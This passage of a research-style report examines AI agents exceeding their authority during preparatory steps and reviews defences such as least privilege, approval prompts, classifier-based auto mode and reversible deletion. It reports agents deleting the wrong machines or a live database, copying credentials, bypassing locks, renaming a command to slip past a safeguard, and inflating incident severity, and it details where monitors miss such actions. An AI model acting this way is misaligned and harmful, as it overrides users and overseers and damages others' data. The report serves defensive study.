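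Another problem is that while some changes to the requests leave out a detail, others give the agent more freedom to deal with the unexpected, which might also give it more authority. Human reviewers checked 25 of the final tasks and accepted 21, judging that the request was realistic, the user wouldn't have expected the harm, and the test detected it correctly. The reviewers agreed with one another only moderately, which is to be expected when judging what a user meant.

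Chen and colleagues also mention ClashBench, which tests whether agents complete a request by disrupting a task that is already running. An export agent that stops a colleague's process to free the disk is a similar case.

### GPT-5.6 in use at OpenAI

AI companies can look for overstepping in real work, and they publish some of what they find in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes three incidents that an automatic monitor flagged in the company's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model claimed to have verified an equation when it hadn't. The other two began when something the model needed was missing.

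In the first of these, a user had authorized the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). The model looked in one place and couldn't find machines with those names. Without asking, it chose three others, stopped the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost, and stopped when the user objected. No preparation could turn other machines into the ones the user had named, so the model could only look elsewhere for those or ask.

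In the other incident, an object-tracking job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. The model searched hidden folders on the local machine for stored credentials and copied access tokens, along with two other files. The user hadn't authorized it to look for credentials or move them between machines.

To compare GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.5, OpenAI took sessions from its staff's coding work, stopped them partway, and had each model continue from the same points. Another model simulated the results of their commands. The monitor then graded the behaviour from 0 to 4, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored real use, though it describes the absolute rates as low.

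OpenAI suspects that persistence is part of the cause. At the highest levels of reasoning effort, which its staff use widely, GPT-5.6 Sol keeps trying for longer than GPT-5.5 did, and instructions that stress persistence can strengthen the effect. More generally, the company blames eagerness to finish and a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model treats anything not clearly forbidden as allowed. That fits Lim and Neo's results, where two models bypassed a lock in most runs until a written rule forbade it.

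Zhang and colleagues found that extra reasoning made no difference, which seems to conflict with this explanation. But they stopped every run after about five minutes or 35 turns, so their test would miss an agent that becomes reckless only after hours of failed attempts.

Part of the increase may also come from better detection. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and in a separate test OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5, which makes them easier to detect.

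The same system card includes a test of data destruction, in which the model has to finish a task without overwriting changes that testers planted in the workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and matched it on a combined measure of avoiding them and finishing the task. Earlier models took the test with extra instructions to be careful, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwrites without those instructions. The near-tie doesn't contradict the monitoring results, because the test covers only a user's recent edits. A model can be careful with those and still delete the wrong virtual machine.

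Other companies report similar behaviour. According to Lim and Neo, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes rare attempts to get around restrictions to reach some version of the user's goal. In one case, a safeguard blocked commands that began with "git", and the model got past it by giving the program another name. Moonshot AI warns that its Kimi K3 model can make unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or unclear requests. OpenAI's test counts overwritten edits, while Anthropic's example is a bypassed restriction, so readers can't tell from these findings whose models overstep more.

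### Why the rates differ so much

The five tests differ in how their scenarios were chosen and in what was counted. The ranges in the last column run from the lowest to the highest result across models, or across combinations of model and harness.

| Test | How the researchers chose scenarios | What counts | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim and Neo | Added three situations to real sessions | One action per situation | 1–94% |
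| Zhang and colleagues | Adapted and varied known incidents | Any action on a list | 10.5–26.6% |
| Qu and colleagues | Kept those that separate careful from careless behaviour | Any forbidden change or sensitive read | 0.2–27.7% |
| Cao and colleagues | Kept those that tempted trial models | Any unauthorized tool call on a list | 2.9–60.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | Altered requests until an agent caused harm | One lasting harm in a finished task | 50.7–72.0% |

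The choice of which scenarios to keep can alone turn a low rate of overstepping into a high one. In an invented example, agents overstep 2% of the time in 900 scenarios and 60% of the time in another 100, for an average of 7.8%. If researchers run each scenario eight times and keep those with at least two oversteps, they will keep about 9 of the first group and 99 of the second. The average in the scenarios they keep is about 55%. Cao and colleagues revised the scenarios that failed their check instead of dropping them, which also raises the rate.

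The measured rate of overstepping also depends on what a study counts. Lim and Neo checked for the specific action and also had a judge rate how far each agent had exceeded its instructions, from 1 to 10. In the read-only scenario, GPT-5.6 Terra got past the lock in 94% of runs, yet its average rating was only 1.75. Zhang and colleagues count an action whether or not it does harm, while Chen and colleagues count only lasting damage in tasks the agent finished. An agent that borrows a colleague's login but makes no lasting change to the files could therefore be counted by Zhang and colleagues but not by Chen and colleagues.

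A test that checks for a fixed list of oversteps will miss any that its designers didn't think to include. Chen and colleagues check for one harm per task and examine only the machine's final state, so an agent passes if it gives everyone access to a folder and then restricts it again. Even a test that finds a very high rate of overstepping can therefore miss some of the oversteps in its own runs.

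### From test results to ordinary use

None of the five tests measures how often preparation does harm in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues built every task around something an agent is known to have done wrong, and most requests don't involve such a situation. They write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to exceed its authority in one, but that would be true only if the user's tasks resembled theirs.

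How often agents overstep in ordinary use depends on both how often the situation arises and how often they overstep when it does. Suppose that a needed file is read-only in 1 of every 100 exports, and that in 1 of every 1,000 the export's credential fails while a colleague's is accessible. If agents bypassed the read-only setting 90% of the time and used the colleague's credential 6% of the time, then in 10,000 exports they would bypass the setting 90 times and use a colleague's credential 0.6 times on average. The 90% and 6% are close to the highest rates that Lim and Neo found, but the frequencies are invented, because the tests create the situation every time and so don't measure how common it is.

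Even good figures for both would give only the number of oversteps. To count the harmful ones, somebody would have to find out which of the 90 locks were there for a reason, and that depends on the people who set them.

OpenAI's monitoring is closer to ordinary use because it covers work that people wanted done. But it covers only one company's staff, who may give agents longer tasks and more access than most users do, and OpenAI cautions that the results are less informative about use outside the company. The monitor also counts false claims of success along with deletions and misused credentials, so its overall rate would not be the rate of harmful preparatory actions.

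User reports, such as those of the deleted notes and the emptied mirror, show that serious harm happens. They can't show how often, because nobody knows how many similar runs ended well, and some people who have lost a file don't know it yet.

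## Limiting preparation through permissions and approval

A written rule stopped most, but not all, of the agents in Lim and Neo's test from bypassing a read-only setting. Permissions don't depend on the agent following a rule. If the export agent's account can't read the file that holds a colleague's credential, the agent can't use that credential, however good its reasons seem. With approval, a person or a program checks the steps that permissions allow before the agent runs them.

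### Least privilege

The standard principle for setting permissions is least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Every user and program should have only the access it needs to do its job. An agent assigned to export a table tonight, for example, should be able to read only that table and write to only one folder, for a few hours.

Few organizations limit accounts to the permissions they need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's finding that accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. Organizations usually give permissions to roles, such as "database administrator", because they could not reissue a person's access for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture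 for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, so software can work out a set of permissions for each task.

Preparation makes that harder, because it's often unclear from the request what access the preparation will need. "Run tonight's export" implies reading the table and writing to the folder. But if the agent finds after starting that the disk is 15 GB short, it will also need permission to delete or move something.

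Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. An older type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. A token that only allows reading that one repository would be safer, but the user's next request might be to fix a failing build, which requires writing code.

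Limiting what a tool can act on is often better than removing the tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at several levels, including the tools shown to an agent, the file or recipient specified in each call, and the access the agent can pass to a helper. The export agent may need a delete command, and one that works only in the agent's own temporary folder does little harm.

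### Broad, narrow and temporary access

There are three main ways to give an agent access it might need:

| Arrangement | What happens when the disk is 15 GB short | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Broad standing access | The agent can delete any folder at once | Any mistake can reach the whole disk, on any night |
| Narrow access, with requests for more | The agent asks for the right to move one folder | Somebody has to be available, and may grant too much |
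| Access for one task and a short time | The agent can move the June exports until 5 a.m. | The limits may not fit the task |

The third arrangement is usually the best, but it depends on well-chosen limits. If the credential lasts two hours and the export takes three, the agent loses access partway through and may start looking for other credentials. The credential should therefore last long enough for a slow export, and the agent should have an approved way to renew it.

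Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible version, in which the agent starts with very little access and can draw on a budget to get more, within limits its owner sets. The budget refills over time. In their illustration, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. The amount deducted also rises as the agent combines three risky properties: exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change or send things outside. The multiplier is 1.5 for one property and 3 for two, and the system never grants the third.

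The agent sees these prices while planning, so it can compare moving a folder with getting administrator rights. This could help, because in an earlier test that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of cases. But they haven't tested their proposal, and they acknowledge that an agent has no natural reason to save its budget.

### Prompts before each step and approval of plans

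In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network (Anthropic, *Choose a permission mode*). This lets a person review these actions before they happen, but users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. If 98 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a perfectly careful user would approve 98% of the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they think harder about plans. However, they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

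A prompt may also give the user too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review played a part in 105. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it approves whatever the script contains. In the Cursor case, a prompt showing only the command that ran the packaging script would have had the same problem.

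*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that people who approve everything may do so out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than trust in the agent. Some users supervise the agent instead of approving each action. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting works for slow mistakes, but the script in the mirror case finished in under two minutes, which left little time to interrupt it.

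Approving a whole plan takes one decision instead of dozens. For the export, the plan might be to delete the agent's temporary files, move the June exports to the second disk, renew the credential and start. The plan has to name the folders and require a new approval before the agent departs from it. Otherwise, an agent that finds the second disk full could treat the old approval as covering whatever it tries next.

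Another way to reduce permission prompts is to put the agent in a sandbox and let it act freely there. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. The sandbox still needs the right boundary, because an export has to reach a real database and a real folder.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model called the classifier judges actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans in August, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that later versions start interactive sessions in it on every plan.

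The system first checks each action against the user's own "deny" and "ask" rules. Reading files, searching, and editing files inside the project then go ahead without the classifier, as do commands the user has narrowly pre-approved. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

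The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because Anthropic didn't want the agent to persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't normally receive command output either, which helps protect it from malicious text but also leaves out useful facts, such as that a folder belongs to a colleague. Anthropic has since made an exception for git commands that could discard unsaved work, so the classifier now receives information about which changes are at risk.

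Anthropic designed auto mode with incidents from its own log in mind, including the search for spare tokens and the skipped deployment check described earlier. In another incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it tried to delete a batch of branches from the shared server. When a user said "cancel my job", the agent chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have been someone else's. An agent also tried to share a script for debugging by putting it on an outside website. In other incidents, agents uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change a live database.

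Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode has stopped inside the company. In one, the user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. The role would have met the condition, but with far more access than the task needed. In another, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public site instead.

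The rules for what a user has authorized are narrower than implied authority in agency law. Anthropic explains in its configuration guide that asking the agent to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize overwriting shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside, stay blocked even if the user requests them. Willison (2026) quotes a default rule from March in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that lets the agent delete local files within the project but doesn't cover irreversibly destroying files that already existed.

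When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if nobody is present.

### What auto mode misses

Anthropic tested the March version of the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. It blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and missed about nine of the overstepping actions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

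The first check alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions but would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second check removes most of those false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a pull request.

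The miss rate rises sharply when requests are vague. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests with a clear goal but an unclear target, extent or level of risk, then examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked. Over a third of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Even among the 160 actions it reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

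Auto mode did worst on cleaning up leftover files, where it missed 92.9%. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often edited the files that record the system's state. Ji and colleagues designed these tasks to be difficult, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They also tested an early version of the classifier, which Anthropic has since changed.

Another weakness is that a command's text may not reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove build leftovers and rebuild the project. The agent runs "make clean && make". In one project, the command deletes only the leftovers, but in another, the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

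Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks with this kind of hidden damage, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then replaced the classifier with a system that runs the command in an isolated copy and shows an approver which files changed. With the same agent and approver model, harm fell to 6.9%, and the system blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. Both the agent and the approver came from companies other than Anthropic, so 62.7% isn't the rate a typical Claude Code user would see. The comparison still shows that an approver can prevent much more harm when it sees a command's effects.

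Anthropic says auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. The documentation Willison quotes also warns that the classifier may allow risky actions if the user's intent is ambiguous or if it has too little information about the environment.

### Auto mode compared with human approval

For a fair comparison, auto mode's misses have to be set against those of the people it replaces. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers blocked it 143 times and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. The full breakdown follows from Anthropic's figures:

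| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, less than half the 30% assumed earlier for a bored principal. Adding their decisions to auto mode's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Fatigue clearly matters, since testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but even fresh testers missed most of the commands.

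People may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so a bad command would have had no consequences for them. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a preparatory step such as using a colleague's credential can look like part of the job. Auto mode's results on vague requests were much worse than 89%, and nobody has tested people on such requests.

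In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that it still let 11% of the commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

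### Agents that share a system

When several agents share a system, one agent's preparation can interfere with another's task. In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) simulated two agents that each had to prepare a software release on the same limited pool of machines. Each agent had instructions identifying its own release, but its account permissions let it cancel or restart either one.

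Kanchi varied whether the agents were rewarded for their own result or for beating the other agent, whether their list of possible actions included actions on the other agent's release, and whether the description of those actions stated the payoff. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times per model. The table shows how many runs included an action on the other agent's release when the list offered one.

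| Reward | Payoff stated | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No agent took these actions when the list omitted them, even though the tools were still available. This suggests that a harness can reduce interference by not listing actions on other agents' work. The first row is probably closest to ordinary use, since few people reward an agent for beating a colleague's agent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never interfered in a combined 100 runs, but they mostly cited harm or unfairness, rather than the assignment, as their reason.

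Kanchi then tested two ways to enforce the assignments while the agents were working. One was a fixed check that refused any action on something the agent hadn't been assigned. The other was a model that judged each call. In this simulation, two agents each had to resolve a security incident before a deadline, and there was enough time to resolve both.

Without a check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted on the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 24. The other agent missed its deadline in 15 of the Sonnet runs and 14 of the DeepSeek runs. With either check, no unauthorized action on the other agent's incident went through. The fixed check guarantees this by design, so the drop in missed deadlines, to at most one in 40 runs, is more informative. With the fixed check, both agents finished in every run, compared with 16 of 40 runs for Sonnet and 21 for DeepSeek without it.

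Blocking didn't prevent all the harm, because an agent could exaggerate the severity of its own incident to get ahead in the queue. Neither check stopped this, since the agent was changing only what it had been assigned. An agent exaggerated the severity in five of the runs with a check, and in one of those runs the other agent missed its deadline. Similarly, an export agent could mark its job as urgent and delay the payroll run.

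The two simulations had only two agents and a clear record of who owned what. Kanchi argues that organizations can't reissue permissions for every task, contrary to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*. But the fixed check comes close to reissuing them if somebody keeps the record up to date. Keeping it up to date is much easier for a nightly export, which needs roughly the same things each time, than for an open-ended request to find out why a server is slow.

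### A permission set for the export

The principal and the system's administrator could agree on these permissions for the export:

| Condition | Grant | Ask first | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk space | Check free space; delete files from the agent's earlier runs in its own temporary folder | Move the June exports to the second disk | Delete or move anything else |
| Credential | Use one issued for this export, with read access to one table, from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m. | Extend it on a slow night | Read other credentials or use another login |
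| Destination | Create new files in the folder | Replace an existing file | Change any folder's permissions |
| Other programs | See which ones are running | Have an administrator restart a service | Stop a process, remove a lock or get administrator rights |

The agent should have its own account, so that the operating system and the database can enforce the limits in the last column. If that account has no access to the backups, the agent can't delete them, whichever command it uses. Rules that match particular words in a command are less reliable. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" doesn't match the same command with an option after "git".

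In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), an agent tried to clear a lock with an administrative command, and a gate outside the agent refused seven attempts. The agent reported that the gate had blocked every credential it tried, including an administrator's token from a backup configuration file. Such attempts were uncommon (5 of 90 steps), but there is good reason to keep credentials out of an agent's reach if it may respond to a refusal by trying them.

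Applied to specific preparations, the permission set has these results:

| Preparation | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete the oldest backups | Stopped |
| Use a colleague's credential from a configuration file | Stopped |
| Let every account write to the destination folder | Stopped |
| Delete the reporting service's log | Stopped |
| Move the June exports just before somebody needs them | Goes through if the principal approves |
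| Delete an old temporary file that another program now uses | Goes through |
| Fill the shared disk with a much larger export than usual | Goes through |
| Slow down the database for everyone while reading the table | Goes through |

A separate account would also have limited the damage in the mirror case, because it could have been allowed to delete the old mirror but not the live files that the junctions pointed to. A storage limit would prevent the agent from filling the disk, and a limit on database use would reduce the slowdown. Protecting the temporary file still depends on the agent's own check, because the agent has permission to delete it.

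Actions in the "ask first" column need someone available to approve them. According to Anthropic, recent versions of Claude Code start unattended runs in Manual mode unless the user chooses another mode, and deny any action that needs approval unless a rule or program has already approved it. Actions in that column are therefore effectively denied when nobody is available, such as overnight, which is another reason to ask early.

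### Whether tight limits make agents useless

Overly strict limits prevent useful work. *FAVA* (2026) describes a system that blocks an action if it can't resolve the risk. The system allowed only 57.7% of harmless actions. If an export needed ten harmless actions and each had an independent 57.7% chance of approval, all ten would be approved about once in 240 attempts.

Strict limits can also lead people to remove them. According to Anthropic, in June 2026 nearly half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that pre-approved shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. A user who would otherwise turn off every prompt is safer with a limit that triggers fewer prompts.

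*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts included a denial. Anthropic measured a false-block rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a session with 50 tool calls would have about an 18% chance of at least one false block, but usually the agent only has to try again. Anthropic also reports that auto mode users on business plans ship about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most active developers adopted it sooner.

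Requiring approval can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On 682 tasks where a careless approach to a legitimate request would cause harm, Wu and colleagues' agent safely completed 57.4% without approval and 48.6% with their effects-based system. Harm fell from 19.7% to 6.7%, but the agent refused or paused for the user more often. On the tasks with hidden damage, approval raised safe completion from 17.6% to 60.8% because the agent often found another way after a block. The effect of approval on task completion therefore depends on whether a safe alternative exists.

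For ordinary tasks, a few well-chosen approval prompts may be enough. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), agents completed all 97 harmless test tasks with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, although the approvers were simulated and always available.

Training can also reduce how often an agent runs into its limits. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to avoid using more access than a task needs. The share of test runs it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, so the added restraint did not keep it from finishing tasks. Tu and Tu still recommend permission gates and sandboxes alongside such training.

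On most nights, tight limits cause little trouble for the export, because the agent needs only the permissions it already has. If the disk is short of space while the principal is asleep, the export may have to wait until morning. A principal who can't accept that delay can give the agent permission in advance to move the June exports, without giving it access to the backups.

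## Making preparatory steps reversible and temporary

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this chain of events:

1. While working on a routine task in a test environment, the agent ran into a credential mismatch.
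2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do that it needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes.
4. The agent deleted the volume with a single request. The volume held live data, not test data.
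5. The backups disappeared too. The newest one PocketOS could still use was three months old.

The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and confirms the request, the token's wide powers and that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. But Railway could see only what reached its own servers, so the evidence for the first two steps is Crane's account. Crane also quotes the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of its reasons, because a model asked to explain itself afterwards may just write something plausible.

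Crane says Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed the backups were gone, but Abdelwahab says the deletion only made them look unavailable and that Railway also kept disaster backups elsewhere. Railway later recovered all the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* also reports. By then, PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday serving people whose bookings they couldn't see.

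### Delayed deletion

At the time, Railway's website kept a deleted volume for 48 hours before erasing it, but a request from a program erased it immediately. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both and now also delays the deletion of backups. During the delay, the system only marks the data as deleted, so the owner can restore it even if the agent was careless.

Somebody still has to notice the harm in time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 incident reports, found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known, noticed later in 10%, and hadn't noticed at all in 8%. A 48-hour delay that starts on Friday afternoon ends on Sunday afternoon, which is too soon for a folder that people open once a month.

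Delayed deletion also interferes with freeing disk space, a common preparation. If the export agent deletes 15 GB of old files to make room, but the system keeps them on the same disk for 48 hours, the agent gains no space during that time. It may then try to empty the trash, which would remove the protection, so emptying the trash should require separate permission. Moving the files to another disk frees the space immediately and keeps them recoverable.

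### Working on a copy, with snapshots

Another approach is to let the agent work on what looks like the real disk but save its changes elsewhere until someone accepts them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that does this. YoloFS stores edited versions of files separately from the originals, and it hides deleted files from the agent but leaves them in place. At the end, the user sees a list of the changes and either applies them to the real files or discards them, and the agent can't apply them itself.

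YoloFS also takes a snapshot of the files after each command. It shows the agent which files the command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a packaging script that deleted the source code. Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, the real files stayed safe in all 11 tasks, and the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight.

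In the other three, the agent accepted the damage, and only the user's review at the end could have stopped it. One script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. The tests had no real user to review the changes. The line "Deleted: src/" is probably easier to judge than the command behind it. But each test project had at most 41 lines of code, and the same line would be much easier to miss among thousands of changed files.

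Claude Code succeeded on 99% of 112 routine tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it, and YoloFS reduced permission requests from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Reading and writing a large file took about as long with YoloFS as on an ordinary file system.

Like delayed deletion, this approach can't free space immediately, because the original files stay on the disk until the user commits the changes. The export agent would need the user to commit the deletion before the export starts, and YoloFS can't undo the deletion once it's committed.

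YoloFS also covers only files. It would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, because the deletion request went to another company's servers. It could have prompted the user for permission before the agent read the file containing the token, if the user's rules covered that file.

### Compensating actions

Some steps change systems that no snapshot covers. The usual remedy comes from database research. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long transaction into short steps and pairs each step with a compensating action that makes up for it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order. For the export, the pairs might be:

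| Step | Compensating action | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Get access to the second disk | Give up the access | Copies of anything the agent read there |
| Move the June exports to it | Move them back | Errors in programs that looked for them meanwhile |
| Pause the nightly backup | Restart it | A late backup |
| Tell colleagues the export is coming | Send a correction | Plans they made after the first message |

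The order matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. If the agent gave up its access to the second disk first, it could no longer move the June exports back.

Several systems bring sagas to AI agents, including two described in *POLAR* (2026). In SagaLLM, a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work. In STRATUS, which repairs cloud services, an undo agent keeps a list of the actions taken and can reverse them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM depends on a model to find both the right compensating action and its inputs, and the model can get either wrong. Such systems are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

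A compensating action is a new action, so it can fail or lack permission. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, imagine an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve an apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands the user's full bank history and biometric ID. A security monitor correctly stops the process, but the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman propose attaching the compensating action to the token that authorizes the original one, though they haven't tested this. For example, a token that lets an agent pause a backup would also let it restart the backup.

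In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it, while *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization. Automatic permission makes sense for restarting a backup the agent paused, but it is riskier for restoring a folder, because the restored version could overwrite somebody's newer work. The permission to undo should last longer than the permission to act. Otherwise, if the export agent's access ends at 5 a.m. and the export fails at 4:59, the agent has one minute to clean up.

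The agent may also not know whether there is anything to undo. If a request to move a folder times out, the folder may have moved anyway. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) has the system check the actual state before retrying. The same check makes sense before a compensating action.

### When a condition lapses before use

A successful preparation can be undone before the agent needs it. Suppose the agent secures a condition at six o'clock for an export at eleven, and other programs break that condition at random, on average once every 20 hours. The chance of a break within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/20), or about 22% for the five-hour wait. If the agent checks again a minute before the export, the chance of a break in that last minute is under 0.1%. But if the export takes three hours and needs the condition throughout, the chance of a break partway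 through is still 14%. The agent can reduce that risk only by holding the condition, so that other programs can't break it during the export.

Security researchers call the gap between checking and acting "time of check to time of use". A July 2026 survey of security for coding agents, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), found only two papers on it. One of them, Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, banking and travel tasks and found a possible gap of this kind in 56. They then tried three defences:

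- Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of such plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of actions caught 25% of them in reference plans and 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Combining the check and the action into one tool shortened the average gap from about 1.8 seconds to 0.08.

With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. The agent ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Combining the check and the action looks the most useful, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting anything.

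*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on information that goes out of date. The agent sees a value, such as a clinic's location or an insurance payment limit, which then changes without notice before the agent acts. The table shows how many tasks each model completed, depending on what it saw just before its final action.

| Model and task | Nothing extra | Reminder with a link | Current value |
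|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, clinic booking | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 5, insurance claims | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, insurance claims | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, insurance claims | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 may have done better on the insurance claims because those instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. The samples are small and come from one simulated workplace. Showing the value also saved the agent some steps, which helped because each task had a limit on actions. Still, the clinic results suggest that a reminder to check again isn't enough. A harness for the export should itself measure the free space just before the export starts, and block it if there is less than 60 GB.

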